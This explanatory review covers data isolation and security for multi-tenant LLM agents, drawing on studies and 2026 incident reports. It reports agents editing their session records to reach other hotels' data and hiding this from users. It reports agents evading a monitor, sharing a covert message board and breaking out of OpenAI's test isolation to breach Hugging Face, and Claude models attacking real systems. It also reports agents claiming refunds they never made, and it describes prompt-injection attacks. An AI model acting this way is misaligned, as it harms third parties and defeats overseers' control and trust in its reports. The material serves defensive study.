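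Filtering can also be slow when a user has access to several hotels. With one hotel, the database can use an index to go straight to that hotel's rows. With several, it has to test whether each row's hotel is on the user's list. The obvious ways of writing this test pass the hotel number through a function, which prevents the database from using the index to find the right rows. On a large table with three permitted hotels, one such query took a median of 5.8 seconds.

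The fix is to have the database turn the list into a small temporary table and look up each hotel in the index. This returned the same results in 0.1 seconds, 57 times as fast as the original version. It works only if the table has an index on the hotel number, and about a fifth of the tables the agents could use had none.

The application module's queries took 1.1 seconds for a user with 10 hotels but 10 seconds for a user with 15, because the database switched to a slower search method somewhere in between. Baig and colleagues trace this to the lack of a combined index on hotel number and deletion date. They could not test the fix because they had only a read-only copy of the database.

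Each request also opened a new database connection, which added 0.64 seconds, partly because the tests ran over a private network link. Reusing connections would save most of that time. But a reused connection that kept the previous user's list of hotels would expose those hotels to the next user, without causing an error in the query or the log. The researchers now think the time saved may justify reusing connections with a careful reset, which they have not built.

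### The hotel experiment

To test whether removing the tenant argument makes a difference, Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight models. In each trial an agent worked on one hotel for a user with access to three. The agent could get data only through a tool server, which the researchers set up in three ways:

- With a hotel argument, the server returned data for any of the user's three hotels.
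- Without the argument, the server took the current hotel from a session record.
- With the argument and a standing instruction, the agent could name a hotel, but its prompt told it never to retrieve data from another one.

The researchers tried three ways of leading the agent to another hotel's data: an ordinary business request from the user to compare two hotels, a false message styled as an official directive, and an instruction injected into a guest's note in the booking data. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log showed that a tool had returned any row from a hotel other than the current one. The table shows leaks out of total trials, with a dash for combinations the researchers did not run.

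| Model | Business request, hotel argument | Business request, no argument | Business request, argument and instruction | False directive, hotel argument | Guest's note, hotel argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | – | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | – | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
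| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | – | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 | 37 of 66 | 9 of 66 |

When the tools had a hotel argument, agents responded to the business request by trying to read the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server allowed all 26 attempts. It also allowed all 46 attempts that followed a false directive or a guest's note. The server's rule was to return data for any hotel the user was entitled to see, so it was certain to allow these attempts, but how often agents would make them was not known in advance.

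The models' responses varied widely. Claude Opus 5 ignored every false directive and guest's note but complied with every business request. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed every false directive but no guest's note, while the GPT-5.6 models refused all three approaches. A firm that relies on its model to keep tenants apart could therefore lose or gain that protection by changing models.

Without the argument, no request for another hotel's data succeeded through the tools. Twelve agents got the data anyway, because they could run commands on the computer that stored the session record as an ordinary file. Some created a new record naming the other hotel, and others altered the one they had. None of the twelve mentioned this in its answer to the user.

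The first monitor caught only five of the twelve agents. It looked for agents using an unfamiliar session record, so it missed the seven that had edited their own. Other agents used the record of a neighbouring trial, and the log attributed their actions to that trial. An investigator who relies on such a log could blame the wrong user.

An agent can't change the session record if it can't reach it, but an agent with access won't necessarily change it. Claude Opus 5 never altered the record in 15 trials with command-line access or in 15 without. In Fandaqah's live system, the signed token replaces the file, and the server rejected all seven kinds of missing, altered or unsigned credential that the researchers tried. The protection requires both removing the argument and signing the scope.

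No data leaked in the 33 trials of the business request with the standing instruction, though a sample of that size can't rule out a true leak rate of 10%. Only the 18 Claude trials show that the instruction had an effect, because the GPT-5.6 models had refused the same request without it. No trials tested the instruction with Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini, the two models that had been willing to alter their session records.

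Another of the paper's results has a similar gap. Baig and colleagues report no leaks in 108 trials that combined a false directive or guest's note with either the missing argument or the standing instruction, and they take this as evidence that the interface withstands blatant injection. But all 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had also ignored those injections when the argument was available.

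### Limiting an agent to the current customer

The experiment holds agents to a stricter standard than the paper's formal security goal. That goal, called scope confinement, requires that for any sequence of tool calls σ made for principal p,

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), over every t in E(p)

where Rows(σ) is the data that the calls return. In other words, an agent must never return data from outside its user's entitlement. All 26 leaks from the business request meet this goal, because the user had access to all three hotels. They count as leaks only because the agent was supposed to be working on one hotel. The formal goal protects the entitlement, while the experiment tests the task scope.

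It's also debatable whether all 26 were failures. A manager of three hotels may have a good reason to compare them, and in these trials the request came from the user. Baig and colleagues answer that neither the model nor the tool can distinguish a legitimate comparison from an improper one, so something else has to make the decision. They are right, but in many real cases the right decision would be to allow the comparison.

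In the experiment, the session record enforced the narrower limit by naming a single hotel. The live system's signed token instead lists every hotel the user may access, and the database filter allows rows from all of them. The live system's log would not reveal the problem, because it records which tables a query read but not which hotel's rows.

To hold an agent to one customer, a firm therefore needs a credential that names only that customer. Trusted software should issue it before the agent reads anything untrusted, and the agent must not be able to change it. When a ticket arrives through Birch's login, for example, the support firm's ticket system could give the agents a signed credential for Birch alone. If an injection in the ticket then made an agent ask for Alder's invoices, the database would return nothing. Work that covers both customers, such as a monthly revenue report, would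 need a separate credential and probably shouldn't involve reading tickets.

### Writing to the wrong customer's account

A credential for one customer protects the others only if the software has identified the right customer. A login identifies customers reliably, but some people contact a firm by phone or chat without logging in, so an agent has to find their account from the details they give.

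Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, studied what happens when two records match those details. They propose that an agent should act only if, for each assumption behind the action, the agent has seen that it holds, the user has confirmed it, or the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. For instance, an agent asked to cancel Sophia Silva's flight assumes that only one reservation matches.

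The researchers first gave 36 older models tasks like this one and varied what the search tool showed. When two reservations matched, the agents went ahead in 79% of runs if the tool returned only the first match, 54% if it returned one match and stated that there were two, and 20% if it listed both. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, never went ahead when the tool stated that there were two matches or listed both, but they did so in 93% to 100% of runs when it returned only the first match with no warning.

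A better model can't solve that last case. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every permitted lookup gives the same results whether one record matches or two, an agent is equally likely to act before asking a question in both situations. Making the agent more cautious would therefore make it ask more often in both, including when only one record matches.

The researchers then used tau-bench, a standard test of customer service agents, in which a shop's agent finds customers by name and zip code using a lookup tool that returns the first match. No two customers in the original data share both details, so the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code. Thirteen older models each handled 87 tasks, with another model playing a truthful customer who would give a street address if asked. The table compares four versions of the lookup tool, and each figure is a percentage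 of conversations.

| Lookup tool | Wrote to the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Named the other customer's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one matching customer exists | – | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match, other customer stored first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| First match, average of both orders | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match, average of both orders | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
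| Every match with partly hidden addresses, average of both orders | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When agents used the original tool and the other customer was stored first, they changed the wrong account or used its payment method in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. Among the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote to the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40, because nothing in the tool's result suggested that another customer existed.

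Listing every match reduced wrong writes but created a privacy problem, because agents often read both customers' profiles to tell them apart. Hiding the house numbers helped, but agents then read out both street names and asked the customer to choose.

The street check avoids both problems by doing the comparison on the server. If two customers match, the tool asks for a street address and returns an account only when the address matches exactly one of them. The agent never sees the other customer's details, so it can't reveal them or choose the wrong account. The zeros in the table follow from this design when the customer is truthful. Agents also completed as many tasks as they did when only one customer matched, which is more informative because the design doesn't guarantee it.

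A written warning was much less effective. It consisted of a note that other customers might match and a rule that the agent must resolve this doubt before treating the customer as identified. On tasks with only one matching customer, the warning cut the two newest models' completed tasks from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80.

These error rates don't show how often agents write to the wrong account in practice, because the researchers deliberately created the matching customers. They also surveyed 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly return just the first of several matches, three of them in benchmarks. Failing to indicate that more results exist is a milder but common fault, found in 40% of the tools from MCP servers and agent toolkits that limit the number of results. In most of those cases, the underlying service provided this information, but the tool's author left it out.

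The street check also shouldn't replace a login, because anyone who knows a customer's address could pass it. If the support firm had two customers called Birch, it would be safest for the firm to take the account from the login and use the street check only to narrow down callers whose identity the firm confirms another way.

### Leaks in the software that runs the model

Even if the database returns only Birch's records to Birch's agent, information from those records can still leak to another customer once the model processes them. A firm that runs its own model usually has one server process text for many customers. The leak can come from any conversations the server saves, or from the cache of earlier calculations it keeps to avoid repeating them.

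*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) tests whether llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models, keeps clients' saved conversations separate. An optional feature lets a client save a conversation on the server and restore it later. The researchers set up two clients, each with its own valid key. One saved a conversation containing a secret, and the other asked the server to restore it. The server did so in all 200 trials. It checked that the second client had a valid key, but not that the saved conversation belonged to that client.

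After each restoration, the second client asked the model to continue the conversation. The model repeated the secret in 126 of 200 trials. The Gemma and Qwen models each repeated it in all 50 trials, Nemotron in 25 of 50, and Phi-4 in only 1 of 50. The other customer's conversation had already crossed the boundary before the model wrote anything, so switching models, even to Phi-4, would not fix the leak. The server needs to record who owns each saved conversation and check this on every request.

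The cache can leak information without returning any text. When a new prompt begins with the same words as an earlier one, the server reuses its earlier calculations and starts answering sooner. With Gemma, the first word of the answer took about 0.3 seconds when the server could reuse the cache and 3 seconds when it could not. A customer who shares the server can measure this delay and learn whether someone else has sent a prompt with a particular beginning. In tests, the delays perfectly distinguished cached beginnings from uncached ones for all four models, even over an ordinary internet connection.

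An attacker may be able to learn much more than a yes or no. Gaire and colleagues describe work by Wu and colleagues (2025) that used repeated guesses to recover large parts of other users' prompts from a shared cache. They recommend separate caches for each tenant, and separate search indexes if agents retrieve documents by similarity. Separate caches reduce speed somewhat, because the server must process text that customers have in common, such as the developer's instructions, once per customer. Each customer's agents can still reuse that customer's cache.

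Text can also remain in the server's working memory after a conversation ends. Ibrahim and colleagues had twelve simulated customers use one llama.cpp server in turn, then recovered prompts from eleven of them. Overwriting selected parts of the memory reduced the number of copies of the text from 110 to 78, but the researchers could still recover prompts from eleven customers. An attacker would need access to the server's memory to read them, so this is a smaller risk than a faulty restore feature that any client can call. In a related test, the researchers found no prompts in the memory they examined after the server process stopped. A firm with strict requirements could therefore run a separate process for each customer and shut it down when the work is done.

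## Limiting each agent's authority and separating test from live systems

Even when each customer's data is well separated, an agent can do harm with access it is meant to have. How much harm depends on five choices, which are easiest to make in this order: which tools the agent has, whose credentials it uses, how long those credentials last, where it may send data, and what machine it runs on.

### Which tools an agent holds

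Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attack needs all three because the attacker gets in through the untrusted content and gets the private data out through the outside communication.

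Willison counts any tool that makes a web request as outside communication because the request can carry data out, even if the tool only loads an image or shows a link for the user to click. A single tool can also supply all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues written by anyone, read private code, and publish changes. Willison thinks MCP makes the problem worse because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and no vendor can protect them from their own combinations.

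Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) extends the trifecta to harms beyond data theft. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The limit applies afresh when a new session starts with an empty context window.

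The table applies both rules to the support firm's agents.

| Agent | Untrusted content | Private data or sensitive systems | Ways to act or send data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | The ticket | Only what the ticket contains | None |
| Planning agent | The summary, which the ticket may have influenced | The customer's account | None of its own, but it instructs the acting agent |
| Acting agent | The decision, which the ticket may have influenced | The refund service, and any account data in the decision | Refunds and email |

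Judged by its own tools alone, each of the three agents passes both rules, but together they have the whole trifecta because the ticket can influence the acting agent, which can send email. Dividing a job among several agents therefore doesn't satisfy either rule unless something stops the untrusted text from affecting later steps. The firm should count capabilities along the whole path from ticket to email.

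The rules also differ on Birch's refund. A wrongful refund discloses nothing, so the trifecta doesn't cover it, but the Rule of Two counts it as a change. The Rule of Two still allows an agent without sensitive access to read untrusted text and change things, which can also be harmful. For example, an agent with no customer data could publish a stranger's false notice on the firm's website. Both rules are useful for spotting a bad design quickly, but a design that passes them may still be unsafe.

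The main objection is that useful agents often need everything on the list. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can be used for. The support firm's agents, for example, must read a ticket, look up an account and send a reply.

This is a strong objection to banning the combination outright, but the firm can also narrow a capability without removing it. For example, with policies like CaMeL's on the email and refund tools, Birch's ticket could no longer determine who receives the email or how much the firm pays. Willison reports that vendors usually fixed such leaks by blocking the route the data left by. He sees no such remedy for people who combine other companies' tools themselves, and advises them to avoid the trifecta entirely.

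### Permissions kept outside the conversation

A limit on tools is reliable only if nothing the model reads can change it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies this idea to teams of coding agents with a system called CapScope.

In CapScope's main example, a developer asks for a repair to a program that is failing its tests. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted an instruction in the test output to replace a security key in one of the program's files. CapScope withholds editing permission from the agent that runs the tests, which has no need to edit anything. A list of forbidden files wouldn't prevent the attack, because the file is an ordinary part of the program, and neither would a single policy for the whole task, because the repair requires editing the code.

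CapScope works in four steps:

1. Before any agent opens a project file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and freezes it as a ceiling on permissions for the whole task.
3. When one agent delegates work to another, it proposes permissions for the new agent. The software grants only those that fall within the ceiling.
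4. Before each tool call, the software checks the permissions of the agent making the call and refuses the call if none of them covers it.

Each permission has two parts: a type of effect (read, write or execute) and a test of the call's arguments, such as whether a file is in a certain folder. If D is the ceiling and C′ is the set of proposed permissions, the new agent receives

C″ = { c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D }

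where c′ ⪯ c means that c′ has the same type of effect as c and is no broader. Delegation can therefore narrow permissions but can't take them beyond the ceiling.

The software stores the permissions outside the context window, so injected text can't add to them. Hardy's capabilities replace file names, but under this design the model still requests a file by name. Naming a file doesn't give the model the right to use it.

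Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed injections in five kinds of text that agents read: the project's introduction, its standing instructions for agents, a file of reusable prompts, a code comment, and the test output. They ran every combination three times under four permission schemes, always with the same four agents and model, qwen3.5-flash.

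| Permission scheme | Repairs completed | Attacks that took effect | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72 of 75 | 47 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 70 of 75 | 46 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 68 of 75 | 33 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 68 of 75 | 3 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list was almost useless because the injected actions would be normal in another task. The shared policy did better, and separate permissions helped most. CapScope didn't make the model harder to mislead. The model still attempted the injected action in 34 of 75 runs, but the software blocked most of these attempts.

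All three successful attacks came through the standing instructions, which the coordinating agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues say an attack can succeed in two ways. A permission may be broader than the subtask needs, or the injection may influence how the coordinating agent describes the subtask, so that the new agent receives the permission the attacker wants. The support firm has a similar weakness if its planning agent reads a summary of Birch's ticket and then decides what the acting agent may do. Fixing the acting agent's permissions before anyone opens the ticket would be safer.

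CapScope more than doubled the average time. Five runs that reached the 15-minute limit account for some of the increase, and the median was 208 seconds. The agents also wasted time by retrying attacks, which happened in 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack. A person watching could have ended those attempts, but the tests didn't allow human intervention.

Seven repairs failed under CapScope. In two, the predicted ceiling left out an edit the repair needed. In two others, the agent running the tests worked out the right edit, but it never reached the agent that could make it. The last three had working code but ran out of time.

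The tests covered only small repairs with a single model. The researchers used the same injections under every scheme, whereas an attacker who knew about CapScope would focus on the coordinating agent. The drop from 33 successful attacks to 3 is still large enough to show that agents on the same task should not share one set of permissions.

### Whose credentials, and for how long

A permission check controls whether a call leaves the agent's software, but the agent's credential determines what the receiving service will do with it. If the acting agent logs in to the refund service as the support manager, the service will accept any refund the manager could make and log it as the manager's. An agent should have its own credential, limited to its job and to the customer it is serving.

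Sharing one credential among many agents causes similar problems. In 2026 OpenAI gave agents in many of its research runs the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents were supposed to work separately, but according to the company's technical report, they used the credential to leave one another notes on the service and didn't need a security flaw to do so. When OpenAI later removed the shared credential from new runs, agents found a way to leave notes without one. Separate credentials help an investigator tell agents apart, but the service must also refuse operations the agents don't need.

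CapScope's permissions last for one session and don't carry over to the next task. If an agent needs a permission outside the ceiling, the software can ask the user to approve that one permission, but the model can't approve it. Credentials can be temporary too. The acting agent needs the refund service only briefly, so its credential could expire within minutes.

A credential with no expiry date remains useful to anyone who finds it. During the same events at OpenAI, an agent found 14 credentials for another company's platform, Hugging Face, in a public dataset. All of them still worked and let the holder change data. Expiry dates could have made the credentials useless by the time the agent found them, though they wouldn't have prevented the exposure.

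### Where data may go and what a sandbox contains

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network connections an agent can reach. If an agent runs malicious code inside one, the damage should stay on a machine that the firm can delete and replace.

CapScope needs a sandbox as well as its permission checks. A permitted test command also runs the project's own code, and CapScope can't monitor what that code does. Search commands can read files outside the folders an agent has permission to read. Bouras and colleagues therefore don't claim that CapScope keeps data confidential.

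A sandbox doesn't prevent the misuse of services that the agent is allowed to contact. Suppose the acting agent runs on a machine that can reach only the refund service and the email service. An injected instruction can't make the agent copy files from the firm's main server or connect to a stranger's website, but it can still make the agent request the wrong refund or email Birch's data to Alder. A list of approved destinations restricts only where requests go, so the firm also needs separate limits on recipients, amounts and types of operation, which the services themselves should enforce.

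A permitted service may forward requests elsewhere, as a Microsoft service did in EchoLeak, so the builder should find out what each approved service can reach. If a sandbox can contact only one internal server but that server can contact the whole internet, code in the sandbox may be able to reach the internet through the server unless the server's own rules prevent it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

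This kind of connection led to the most serious containment failure of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access and could connect only to the internal package service. Most were also supposed to be isolated from one another.

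The package service broke both kinds of isolation because it could reach the internet to download software, and agents in different runs could all write to it. Agents first used it as a message board in May. Later that month they found a flaw that let them send internet requests through the service, and they used the board to share what they had learned. After OpenAI repaired the service in early July, agents found another flaw and rebuilt the board.

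Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to the benchmark broke into parts of the production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained limited internal data, production credentials and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models or datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

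The agents could tell that Hugging Face was not part of the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that recognised it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope". Another agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face. A different agent then posted a go-ahead on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had paused treated this as authorisation, although nobody with authority had approved it. No attacker had written the message, but it served as an approval without being verified, just as Birch's claim did in the support firm.

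OpenAI attributes much of the agents' persistence to the test itself. Before the incident, the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring also checked how they had found it. The agents also had no safe way to stop when a task seemed impossible.

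OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the benchmark but decided not to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity took down the package service. OpenAI removed their access and resumed testing on 7 July, before the people leading the response understood what the message board was.

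The company has since introduced more isolated sandboxes and network controls meant to prevent one compromised service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. It monitors the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

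OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with the incident in mind, so a different kind of failure might be harder to catch. In another test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. OpenAI had left those protections out of the original evaluation to measure what the models could do. A firm that removes safeguards for a test therefore needs stronger isolation than it uses in ordinary service.

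Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced the affected credentials, and tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. It also changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### Tests left open to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, adds a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

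All four cases occurred in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several AI developers. Each model had to find secret information on a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it assumed | What it did |
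|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Everything was simulated | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Took user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | It was using a complete copy of the internet | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it realised the system was real |
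| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

In July Anthropic mostly blamed the test setup, because the models had been told something false. By September it had concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

Its researchers reached this view partly by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. With clearer evidence that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single tool outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns. Opus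 4.7 responded better to information about its authority, and went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in an outside service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta gave NPR no further details (WUWM, 2026), so it isn't known what the model assumed. Google confirmed that Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May during another of Irregular's tests. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the models took no information.

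Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how its tests reached a real target. Irregular had checked that the name of its fictional company was unused, but missed a little-known website with the same name. With the internet connection open, some models went to that website instead of the simulated one. In a statement reported in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that this was not a sandbox escape. That seems right for these cases, since the models didn't have to break anything to get online.

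Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular says the failures occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because they were rare and because Irregular's monitoring had to pick out real attacks in logs full of simulated ones.

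Irregular disabled the scenario and expanded its manual reviews. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone can register a matching website at any time. Anthropic hardened its test environments, added monitoring, and set requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do so on the real internet.

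Closing the connection also can't help when a test requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### A simulation notice is an unverified input

In Anthropic's tests, the people entitled to give the model instructions wrongly told it that it was offline. An information-flow system would have correctly labelled the prompt as trusted, because no outsider had altered it. But trusted authors can be wrong, and in this case neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open.

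The prompt combined an instruction with a claim about the network. The evaluator had the authority to give the instruction, but that authority couldn't make the claim true. An evaluator can permit a model to attack a practice target, but calling a stranger's server a practice target doesn't authorize an attack on it.

Test systems should therefore be separated from live ones through the network and credentials, so that the separation holds even if the prompt is wrong. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs as they ran would have helped it find the problem sooner. It also thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The results with Opus 4.7 partly support this, but the reruns of Mythos 5 suggest that wording alone is not reliable.

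The support firm could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it tested a new planning agent on copies of old tickets and told the agents that no refund was real. If the test server still has a working credential for the live refund service, any refund the agents issue to Birch will pay out real money. The test server should have only credentials that the live service rejects. The firm should also ignore any statement in a ticket that the system is in test mode, since a customer cannot know this and may have a reason to lie.

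The same false belief can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Monitors that could block actions during the run did catch the behaviour. A monitor that judges whether an action was harmful should use network records to determine what the machine was connected to, because the model's account may repeat the mistake that caused the harm.

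## Testing the boundaries and judging the result

A test can mislead in the same way as that monitor if it relies on the agent's account of what happened. Suppose the support firm writes a practice ticket with a false claim from Birch, to see whether its agents will pay an unjustified refund, and no refund goes out. The agents may have ignored the claim. The acting agent may have requested the refund, and the refund service refused it. Or the reading agent may have crashed before it opened the ticket, in which case the test doesn't show how the agents or the refund service would handle the claim.

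### What to record

For every run, the firm should record whether an agent attempted a forbidden action, whether the system allowed it, and whether the agents finished the legitimate task.

| Attempted | Allowed | Task finished | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | Yes | The model resisted this attack on this occasion |
| Yes | No | Yes | The attack misled the model, and a control outside it worked |
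| Yes | Yes | Yes | A breach that the user may never notice |
| No | – | No | The attack never reached the agent, or a defence also blocked the real work |

Baig and colleagues logged attempts separately from leaks in their hotel experiment so they could tell whether the server had refused a request or the model had declined to make one. But a count of zero attempts doesn't necessarily mean the model declined. When their MCP tools had no hotel argument, a valid call could not name another hotel, so the log contained no attempts regardless of what the model was trying to do.

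*ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, checks before each run that the attacker's goal is not already true, because a leftover change to the site could otherwise count as a successful attack. It also records whether the agent engaged with the injected text, separately from the final outcome, since a run in which the attack never reached the agent should not count as a pass.

### Why the agent's word is not enough

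Agents often report success when nothing has happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no such refund. Advani compared closing messages with the data in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, the successor to the tau-bench test of customer service agents. The agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail tasks they failed. The figure was 3% for telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, but one domain is not enough to establish that the checking made the difference.

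Asking a second model to read the transcript doesn't solve this. Advani tried five judge models with several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of a finished task. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83, but Advani recommends such classifiers only for choosing which runs to examine. In security tests, an injection that misleads the agent may also mislead the model judging it, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*.

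Testers should judge the result from records that the agent can't write, such as the server's log of calls and the data before and after the run. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated workspaces, counts an attack as successful only if independent evidence confirms the intended effect. An agent's written agreement to do something harmful doesn't count as success, and neither does a failed attempt.

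This standard is right for measuring harm, but it can hide a near miss. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a banking assistant that read an invoice containing an injection, selected the attacker as the payee and asked the user to confirm the payment. The test ended there, and the attack counted as a failure because no money had moved. But a user who approves most requests might well have approved this one. The firm would learn of the danger only if it also recorded the attempt.

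### AgentDojo and its successors

AgentDojo, which researchers have used widely since 2024, judges agents by changed data. It has four simulated environments: an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same environment. The first version had 97 user tasks, which gave

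(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 security tests

For each user task and each attacker goal, a short program compares the environment before and after the run and returns yes or no. The benchmark then calculates the share of tasks the agent finishes with and without an attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal. *SecOPD* (2026) notes that an agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's goal in the same run. *SecOPD* used a later version of the benchmark with 949 tests, and all the added tests are in the office suite.

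A good score can reflect the choice of tasks as much as the defence. In one of the original experiments, an agent chose its tools before reading anything untrusted, and the attack success rate fell to 7.5%. Many of the user tasks only required reading data, while the attacks required changing or sending something. But in 17% of the tests, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. That share would be much higher at the support firm, where most tasks end in an email or a refund.

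Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found faults in the scoring as well. Some injections overwrote information the task required, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could finish the task. One check required a colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so it failed an agent that sent the right message and then another. After the researchers repaired such faults, an undefended GPT-4o finished 72% of tasks under attack, up from 61%. They also built a simple filter that used a model to rewrite tool output, and it stopped every standard attack. When they tried a series of stronger attacks in the Slack environment, 30% got through. Of those 30 percentage points, 12.5 came from fixed attacks disguised as harmless data and 17.5 from attacks that adapted to the filter.

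Debenedetti and colleagues intended researchers to keep adding attacks to the benchmark, but many used only the ones supplied. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended it with a program that revises its attacks according to whether they succeed. PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini, let through 28% of the revised ones. Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user let the content that the agent read determine what it should do.

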